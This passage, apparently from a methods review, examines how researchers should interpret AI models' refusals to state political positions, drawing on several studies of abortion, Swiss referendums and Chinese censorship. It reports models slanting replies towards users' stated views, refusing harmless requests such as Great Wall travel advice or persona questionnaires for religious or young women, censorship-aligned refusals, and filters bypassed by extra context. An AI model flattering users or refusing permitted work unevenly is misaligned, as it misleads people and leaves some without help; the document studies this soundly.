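For each system, Timoneda calculated a *slope*, the average change in position for each step from the conservative end of the identity scale to the liberal end. A positive slope means the system's answers move towards the user's view. The table gives the abortion results with refusals left out, with refusals scored as 5, and with worst-case bounds.

| System | Scored answers | Slope, refusals left out | Slope, refusals scored 5 | Worst-case bounds on the slope |
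|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 649 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Grok 4.3 | 122 | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 178 | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 135 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | None | None | −3.00 to 3.00 |

GPT-5.5's bounds are both above zero, so its positions on abortion moved towards the user whatever its few missing answers would have been. But the size of the movement over the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal could be anything from about 1.3 to 4.3 points. The bounds treat the observed answers as exact, so random variation between conversations adds some further uncertainty.

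The bounds on Claude's slope are consistent with strong movement towards the user, strong movement away, or none. The slope of 0.30 describes the 65 answers Claude gave, and the data are not enough to infer the direction of the others. Scoring refusals as 5 lowers the slope to 0.02, mostly because the researcher filled in so many 5s. The same coding cuts DeepSeek's slope by three quarters.

On climate change, scoring refusals as 5 had the opposite effect for Gemma. Nearly all the answers it gave agreed with the scientific consensus, but it declined to take a position in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Scoring those replies as 5 raised its slope from 0.20 to 0.69, which makes Gemma appear to move towards the sceptics' view much more than its answers did.

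A slope can be statistically significant and still depend heavily on what the missing answers would have been. On Catalan independence, Claude gave only ten scorable answers to users who had revealed a view. The slope for those answers, 0.51, was significant at the 5% level, but its worst-case bounds were −2.94 to 2.96. DeepSeek refused 35% of the time on the same topic, but its slope of 2.25 was strong enough that the worst-case bounds, 0.69 to 2.44, stayed above zero.

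### Lee bounds on the same data

Worst-case bounds are nearly useless for systems that refuse three quarters of the time, so Timoneda also calculated Lee bounds, which were not in his registered plan. The Lee bounds apply to the difference in average position between answers to strongly liberal users and answers to strongly conservative users, who are four steps apart, so they are not on the same scale as the slopes.

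| System | Answered, strongly liberal | Answered, strongly conservative | Lee bounds | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 35% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 14% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26% | 16% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31% | 9% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |

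If monotonicity holds, DeepSeek's answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users were at least 7.8 points apart on a 10-point scale in the conversations where it would have answered either group. Those make up at most 16% of conversations. The evidence for Mistral is weaker than the table suggests, because accounting for random variation widens the range of possible differences to between 0.02 and 3.33 points. For Claude, the method has to discard 86% of the answers to strongly conservative users to match the few that strongly liberal users received. That leaves about seven answers, and the range of possible differences includes zero.

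Monotonicity is difficult to interpret in this experiment. With human subjects, it is a claim about people who differ from one another. Here, every user with a given identity sends the same scripted messages, so the conversations differ only because the system's replies vary. Saying that a particular conversation "would also have been answered" under another identity is therefore a claim about how the random variation in replies would have turned out.

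Pooling the three questions in each conversation adds another complication. By one judge's count, Grok took a position on the opening question with 34% of strongly liberal users and 2% of strongly conservative ones. After the second press, the rates were 30% and 32%. The pooled figures therefore compare many answers that liberals received at once with answers that conservatives received only after pressing. Using only the answers to the second press avoids this, and because the response rates are so close, almost nothing needs trimming. Those answers averaged 3.93 for strongly liberal users and 0.31 for strongly conservative ones. The difference of 3.6 falls inside the pooled Lee bounds, which makes the result for Grok more convincing, though it comes from only 31 answers.

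Timoneda compared only the two extreme identities. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends Lee bounds to treatments with more than two levels, so researchers could in principle apply them to all five identities.

### Whom the systems answered

Researchers can estimate how often a model takes a position without guessing what it would have said when it didn't take one. On abortion, Claude took a position in 48 of 139 replies (35%) to strongly conservative users, and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. It gave some of those conservative users a pro-choice answer and others a pro-life one. The clearest difference in how Claude treated users was therefore how often it answered, and averaging its positions would hide this difference.

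A slope can also hide such a difference. Timoneda reports that Grok's refusals had no overall trend across the five identities, and describes Grok as refusing users equally. But by one judge's count, Grok answered 29% of the time for strongly liberal users, 15% for moderately liberal ones, 7% for undecided ones, 33% for moderately conservative ones and 16% for strongly conservative ones. These rises and falls cancel out when a straight line is fitted to them. Reporting the share answered for each group avoids this problem.

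The pattern also changed with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused almost everyone, while DeepSeek answered most users and followed their views closely. Grok answered 56% of the time when the user strongly favoured Spanish unity and 5% when the user strongly favoured independence. Every system condemned Nazism when a user expressed sympathy for it, and did so as strongly as it did with neutral users.

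Pineapple on pizza served as a control, and all six systems, including Gemma, moved towards the user's stated taste. Timoneda concludes that the systems can adapt to a user's views and that training or other rules limit this on contested subjects. The control shows that the systems could respond to what users had said, but it cannot show which way Gemma would have moved on abortion if it had answered.

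After the abortion questions, the same users asked whether people should have free access to guns, a subject they had not mentioned. Only Grok's answers appeared to follow the user's view on abortion. A bare "Yes" made up 35% of its scorable answers to strongly conservative users and none of those to liberal users. Grok's slope was 0.27 using both judges' scores, but it fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant using Claude's alone. Because the judges saw the reply without the question, Claude had scored both a bare "Yes" and almost every bare "No" as 5. Even when willingness and position are modeled separately, the position estimate still depends on reliable scoring.

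### When a model declines everything

Gemma never took a position on abortion, so its share answered is zero and it has no mean position. The worst-case bounds on its average are the two ends of the scale. The bounds on its slope, −3 and 3, are the steepest slopes possible on a 10-point scale. If every answer to conservatives were 0 and every answer to liberals were 10, the fitted line would rise by 3 points per step, and if the answers were reversed, it would fall by 3.

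More elaborate methods do no better. Lee's method needs some answers under both identities, and a selection model needs some observed positions to fit. An item response model could estimate how strongly Gemma tends to decline, but its second stage, which estimates position, would have no data. If Gemma answered questions on other subjects, the item response model could predict Gemma's view on abortion from those answers, but only by assuming that its views on abortion fit the same pattern.

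A researcher can still report willingness with some precision. Gemma took no position in any of 300 separate conversations, so the chance that it takes one in such a conversation is probably below about 1%. This estimate applies to Timoneda's scripts, and the chance could be quite different with another prompt.

Other replies in the conversation may also contain evidence of a model's position. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score each system's replies while users were still describing their views on abortion. Gemma's replies to strongly liberal users became more pro-choice over the first three statements, rising from 6.04 to 7.03, before falling to 5.05 at the fourth. DeepSeek and Mistral, which refused about three quarters of the direct questions, moved further towards the user's position with each statement. By the last one, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly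 conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones.

These scores measure the slant of a reply to somebody's opinion. Agreeing politely with a user differs from answering a survey question, so the scores cannot fill in the missing answers. They do show that a system may give a user a slanted reply and later decline to state a position. A study that records only the answer to the final question will miss that slant.

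## What a refusal shows about a model

Gemma 4 took no position on abortion in any of Timoneda's conversations, and no statistical method can recover an answer that a model never gives. The refusals are still evidence, but they could reflect a commitment to neutrality, an opinion hidden by training, the absence of any opinion, or an automatic reaction to certain words. Each explanation implies something different about the model's values and predicts a different pattern of refusals.

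### Four readings

The *reticence* reading treats a refusal as expressing a value. Judges and civil servants have political opinions, but most think it wrong to use their position to promote them. A model that talks to millions of people has an even stronger reason to hold back. If a developer trains a model to discuss abortion without taking sides, as Anthropic says it does, then declining to answer reflects the model's values, and a researcher who records the refusal as missing data discards a real answer.

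According to the *hidden position* reading, later training changes what a model writes when someone asks for its opinion but leaves the opinion in place. Pre-training exposes the model to a great many opinions, and these are unlikely to balance out exactly on every question. The resulting lean could still affect a summary or a recommendation, even when a refusal hides it from a researcher who is trying to measure it.

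On the *no position* reading, the disclaimer "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" is accurate. A model can argue for either side of most issues and play characters who disagree with each other, and paraphrasing a question can switch its forced answer from "agree" to "disagree". Perhaps these answers don't reflect a stable opinion, in which case a model that picked a number on a survey scale would be making it up.

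On the *filter* reading, a refusal has little to do with the question. Developers train models and build filters with examples of content to avoid, and both can end up reacting to surface features such as a politician's name or the word "abortion". A refusal triggered this way reveals nothing about the model's values.

| Reading | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reticence | The model declines contested questions and answers settled ones, in every language and for every user | Large changes in refusal when only the language or format changes |
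| Hidden position | When the model does answer, its answers lean the same way | Answers that change sides with the language or wording |
| No position | Answers, when they appear, follow the prompt | A consistent lean across languages and formats |
| Filter | The model declines whenever certain words appear, even in harmless questions | Refusals that stop when the same words appear in a longer text |

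More than one reading can be true of the same model. For example, a filter that a developer uses to enforce a policy of reticence could also hide a position. Different models may also refuse for different reasons. Claude and Grok usually declined to discuss their view of abortion but readily gave one on pizza, so they fit the reticence reading better than Gemma, which often avoided both.

### Nine models and 48 Swiss votes

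Switzerland holds frequent national referendums and publishes an official booklet on each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used these booklets to vary the language and the amount of information while keeping the political question the same. The study had nine models vote on 48 proposals that Swiss citizens had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. The brief prompt contained only the booklet's summary. A longer prompt added factual background, and the full prompt also included the arguments for and against. Every prompt included an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" in the language of the text.

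Three of the nine models refused often in some settings:

| Model | Setting | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Brief text, German | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Romansh | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full text | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | Two longer texts, French | 50–73% |
| Grok 4.20 | Two longer texts, German | 22–27% |
| Grok 4.20 | All other settings | Under 9% |
| Mistral Large | Brief text, Romansh | 42% |

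Barmettler counted ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some of the refusals may be balanced replies that take no position, or answers that include an explanation when the prompt had ruled explanations out. Longer prompts may also lead to longer replies, which could account for part of Grok's increase.

Reticence about contested questions does not easily explain why Gemini's refusal rate differed between Romansh and German, or between the full text and the summary, because the proposals were equally contested in each case. Only the full text contained the arguments, but the idea that a responsible voter should hear both sides first does not fully explain the difference either. Barmettler also gave the models Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and Gemini refused 83.6% of its questions even though the prompts included arguments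 for and against every proposal. Something else about the full booklets must therefore have mattered, perhaps their length or the simpler choice between yes and no.

Barmettler attributes the refusals to safety filters that extra context can bypass. A simple filter that blocks any prompt containing a forbidden word cannot explain Gemini's results, because the full text contains everything in the summary and should have triggered the filter at least as often. The title and date of each vote also stayed in German in all four language versions, so they cannot explain the difference between German and Romansh. A filter that classifies the text as a whole could still be responsible, since it may rate a short request for a political verdict as riskier than a long official document that ends with the same request.

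Mistral's votes are difficult to reconcile with a hidden position. With the brief text, it voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It answered only about 28 of the 48 proposals in Romansh, but the missing votes can't explain the difference. If all of them had been no, its Romansh yes rate would still be 48%, nearly three times the German rate. Mistral may understand Romansh poorly, but in that case its Romansh answers don't express a settled view of the proposals either.

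Grok's answers also changed with the prompt. It voted yes on 6% of the proposals after reading the brief German text, and on 25% of the 36 it answered after reading the full text. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals. The interpretation that a model has no position is therefore much more plausible for some models than for others.

Four of the 72 models refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions, and Barmettler excluded them. Besides Gemini 3.1 Pro, these were QVQ-72B (53.7%), o1-preview (32.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash (25.4%). After two further exclusions for other reasons, the remaining 66 models all fell within a narrow centre-left region. The four models excluded for refusals do not necessarily lean the same way.

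The referendum results are a reason for caution about inferring the answers a model withholds from the ones it gives, because its answers on one political test may be a poor guide to its answers even on another. The eight models that Barmettler could compare on both tests mostly agreed best with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but with centrist parties in the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether its referendum votes leaned left or right (the correlation was −0.25 and not significant), though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

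### Chinese and American models on Chinese politics

Language can affect refusals, but the country where a developer works may matter more. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages the Chinese government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, and detected refusals using a length limit and phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know".

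When the prompts were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

These were mostly requests for information, such as who a particular dissident is. A model needs no opinion to say that Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize, so the lack of a position hardly explains these refusals. Ignorance is a more serious alternative. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text may know less about these subjects, and "I do not know" is on the list of phrases counted as refusals.

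Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, as the explanation predicts, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects the government allows people to discuss, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to explain their refusals. The gap between sensitive and less sensitive questions is probably larger than reported, because Pan and Xu compared the 30 questions with the full set of 145, which includes them.

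The pattern looks like a policy of avoiding what the government censors. Chinese regulations require something close to that. Of the four models, only ChatGLM was in a version released before the rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often. Pan and Xu do not claim that the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower rate just as well.

One refusal fits the filter explanation better. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall popular with tourists. Pan and Xu suggest that the cause may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. If so, the model or a filter reacted to a political association in a question that was not about politics.

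Some of the answers were as uninformative as refusals, so a low refusal rate would not have shown that a model was open about the subjects it was asked about. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another reply, to a question about internet censorship, left out the system of blocks known as the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored.

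Even such a clear policy does not show which side a model would take. A model that won't discuss the 1989 crackdown does not necessarily favour the government's account. In Ko's tests, the version of Qwen altered not to refuse tended to affirm that the army fired on civilians, though Ko tried only three pairs of statements on the subject.

### Topic and wording in two older studies

If refusals reflect reticence, they should be most common on the most divisive subjects. For *CIVICS* (2024), Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues collected 699 statements on five contested subjects from governments, political parties, campaign groups and news agencies. They asked five open models from 2023 and 2024 whether each statement was true, and told them to answer before explaining. They presented the German, French, Italian and Turkish statements both in the original language and in English. Another model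 labelled 351 of the replies as refusals.

Pistilli and colleagues conclude from the number of refusals that LGBTQI rights and immigration were the most sensitive topics. But the topics had different numbers of statements. The design implies about 6,290 replies in total, and dividing the refusals by the replies on each topic gives a different picture. (The figures for disability rights correct one entry in the published table that conflicts with its own totals.)

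| Topic | Refusals | Replies | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 75 | 1,220 | 6.1% |
| LGBTQI rights | 110 | 1,870 | 5.9% |
| Disability rights | 64 | 1,100 | 5.8% |
| Social welfare | 99 | 1,905 | 5.2% |
| Surrogacy | 3 | 195 | 1.5% |

Refusal rates hardly differed between topics, except for surrogacy, which had few statements. The models refused about as often on disability rights as on immigration, although immigration is usually far more divisive.

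Language made a larger difference. Statements from Germany produced 29 refusals in German and 77 in English translation, while those from Italy produced 23 in Italian and 52 in English. The content was the same in both languages, so the topic and the position expressed cannot explain the gap. Developers may have used mainly English examples to train these models to refuse, though the study did not test this. However, Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English.

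The number of refusals depended most on the model, with Qwen accounting for 257 of the 351. Its most common stated reason was that it lacked access to real-time information, which makes sense as a response to "Is the following statement true?" but has little to do with political neutrality. Llama's most common reason was the risk of a response that "perpetuates harmful" ideas. A single refusal rate for the five models would combine claims of ignorance with objections to the content. The stated reasons don't prove what caused the refusals, because training can teach a model to give a particular reason when it refuses.

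Models could respond differently to the same statement. One statement, from an Italian LGBTQI organisation, accused supporters of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni of targeting LGBTQI people with propaganda. Llama called it true, Command-R called it false, and Gemma declined because it could not give "subjective opinions or political endorsements". Since the other two models answered, the statement alone did not cause Gemma's reticence.

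An earlier study of moral choices gives more support to the idea that refusals reflect reticence. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave 28 models 687 clear dilemmas and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear dilemma, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In an ambiguous one, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. Some models had refused when asked directly, so the team added an instruction not to begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot".

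With this instruction, only Google's PaLM 2 refused any of the clear dilemmas, returning an empty reply in about 1% of cases. But several models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still refused ambiguous dilemmas. Many of the clear dilemmas also describe killing or injury, so a filter that reacted to violent words should have blocked some of those too. These models seem to have responded to the difficulty of the choice, as both the reticence and no position readings predict.

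Their other answers help to distinguish those two readings. When PaLM 2 did answer the ambiguous dilemmas, it usually had a clear preference, which was fairly stable across six versions of each question. It also agreed closely with GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. So a model that refuses some difficult questions can have consistent preferences on others, though this does not establish that it has a preference on the dilemmas it refused. If a model gave no valid answer to a version of a question, Scherrer and colleagues scored it as equally likely to choose either action, which is a form of midpoint coding.

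Scherrer and colleagues suspect that safety training gave these models their shared preferences. If they are right, safety training may have created both the preferences and the refusals. The usual account, in which pre-training creates an opinion and safety training hides it, would then be too simple.

On clear dilemmas, some of the smallest models copied the words "I cannot" from the instruction meant to prevent refusals, then continued with random text. Scherrer and colleagues did not count these replies as refusals. But small models also had some of the highest refusal rates on the ambiguous dilemmas, where they often wrote little more than "I cannot". At least some of these apparent refusals may also have been copied from the instruction.

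### Refusing to play some people

Models can also refuse when a researcher asks them to answer as somebody else. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-item questionnaire that measures the stigma women feel after an abortion. The researchers described 627 fictional women by age, race, education, religion and reproductive history, and had each model fill in the questionnaire three times as each woman.

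Of six models, only Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly refused the whole questionnaire. It did so at least once for 107 of the 627 women (17%), and on all three attempts for 17 of them. Its refusal rate was higher for women aged 15 to 18, women who had not finished high school, very religious women, and women in the "Other" category for race or ethnicity. These groups can overlap, since many 15-year-olds have not finished high school.

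The questions were identical for every woman, so the differences come from the descriptions. The prompt also asked for the fictional woman's feelings, not the model's opinions, so neither a lack of opinions nor a commitment to keeping them private explains why the model declined.

A rule about sexual topics and minors might explain the refusals for the youngest group, but not those for very religious adults. For 90 of the 107 women, the model also completed at least one attempt without refusing, so a fixed rule that checks only the prompt could not have produced those refusals. A learned association between certain descriptions and sensitive content seems more likely. The larger Llama 3.1 70B completed the questionnaire for all 627 women, so the cause was probably specific to the smaller model.

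Sharma and colleagues report these refusals separately because refusals can remove from the results the people the questionnaire was meant to study. The analysis of Llama's stigma scores excludes the 17 women with no completed questionnaire.

### What "don't know" can reveal about people

Much of the appeal of the hidden position reading comes from research showing that people's non-answers can contain information about their opinions. Krell's *Silent Identities* describes a well-known example from the 1992 National Election Study in the United States. More than a third of respondents said "don't know" when asked about government efforts to integrate schools. Most of those who answered were in favour, so dropping the "don't knows" made integration look popular. But many who said "don't know" were opposed and feared that others would think badly of them.

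Non-answers can be informative even when the question isn't about policy. Krell analysed the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and gave each person a score from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative) on five issues, including abortion and immigration. People who were "not sure" whether they owned a gun scored 19 to 28 points higher than everyone else, a large gap given that self-described liberals and conservatives differ by about 50 points. Most people presumably know whether they own a gun, and Krell suggests that some gun owners distrust political institutions and prefer not to tell a survey.

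Whether people who don't answer lean left or right depends on the question. People who were "not sure" about the state of the economy were 8 to 19 points more liberal than others. Krell suggests that some Democrats may have thought the economy was doing badly but did not want to criticise President Biden. On household income, people who preferred not to answer were only slightly more conservative. So even for people, we can't infer a political side from a refusal without other evidence about who tends to refuse.

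The reasoning behind such conclusions can be written as a formula. After a "don't know", the odds that a person opposes a policy are

prior odds × P("don't know" | opposes) / P("don't know" | supports).

Suppose that 100 people are evenly divided on a policy, and that social pressure leads half of its opponents but only a fifth of its supporters to say "don't know". Of the 35 people who say "don't know", 25 are opponents, so a "don't know" raises the odds that a person opposes the policy from 1 to 2.5. Of the 65 who answer, 40 are supporters, so support appears to be 62% when it is actually 50%. The "don't know" is informative because social pressure affects one side more than the other.

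A model's refusal to answer a question about abortion could easily provide no evidence of which way it leans. A developer can train a model to decline such questions, whatever it would otherwise have said. If a model with a pro-choice lean and a model with a pro-life lean would both decline 95% of the time after this training, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a refusal doesn't change the odds of either lean. The usual explanation for why people hide unpopular opinions also doesn't apply, because a model has no reputation to protect with an interviewer.

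The ratio need not be exactly 1. If human raters penalised offensive answers on one side of an issue more than on the other, training might suppress that side more, and a refusal would then be some evidence that the model favours that side. Among the models that Wachter and colleagues trained to lean left or right, the right-leaning versions avoided taking a side three to four times as often as the left-leaning ones, which hints at such an imbalance. But the two sets of training examples may have differed in other ways, and the same gap might not appear in models that acquired their lean from pre-training.

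Krell could also draw on thousands of people who answered some questions and not others. A language model is a single respondent, however many times the researcher repeats the question. Comparing 20 models provides less evidence than comparing 20 independent respondents, because developers use similar data and training methods. The researcher would also need to infer a missing answer from the model's other answers, but the training that made it decline the question may have shaped those too.

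### A policy without a side

Refusals are therefore better evidence of how a model treats questions and people than of what it favours. The Chinese models' refusals matched the government's sensitivities closely enough to suggest a deliberate policy. That matters to anyone who relies on those models for information, whichever side the models would take if they answered. The evidence for a policy is much weaker when refusals vary with features that no sensible policy would be based on. For example, Gemini votes more readily when referendum questions are in Romansh than when they are in German.

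Unequal refusal can also be a harm in itself. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to answer when asked to respond as a very religious woman, and, in the study by Kashif and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was less likely to answer prompts about North Koreans. Neither finding shows an attitude towards these groups. The model might avoid them because its training associated them with danger, or because its training discouraged stereotypes about them. In either case, the people affected get less help, and a researcher can measure the difference without knowing the cause.

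Researchers need a model's answers to find out which side it favours. If the model declines every version of a question, they can't tell whether it has a leaning it doesn't express or no leaning at all.

A model's refusal rate can also change with the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the Swiss votes when given a brief German text, but it refused none of the scored questions in Hung's study. Either result alone could mislead a reader about how willing the model is to answer political questions.
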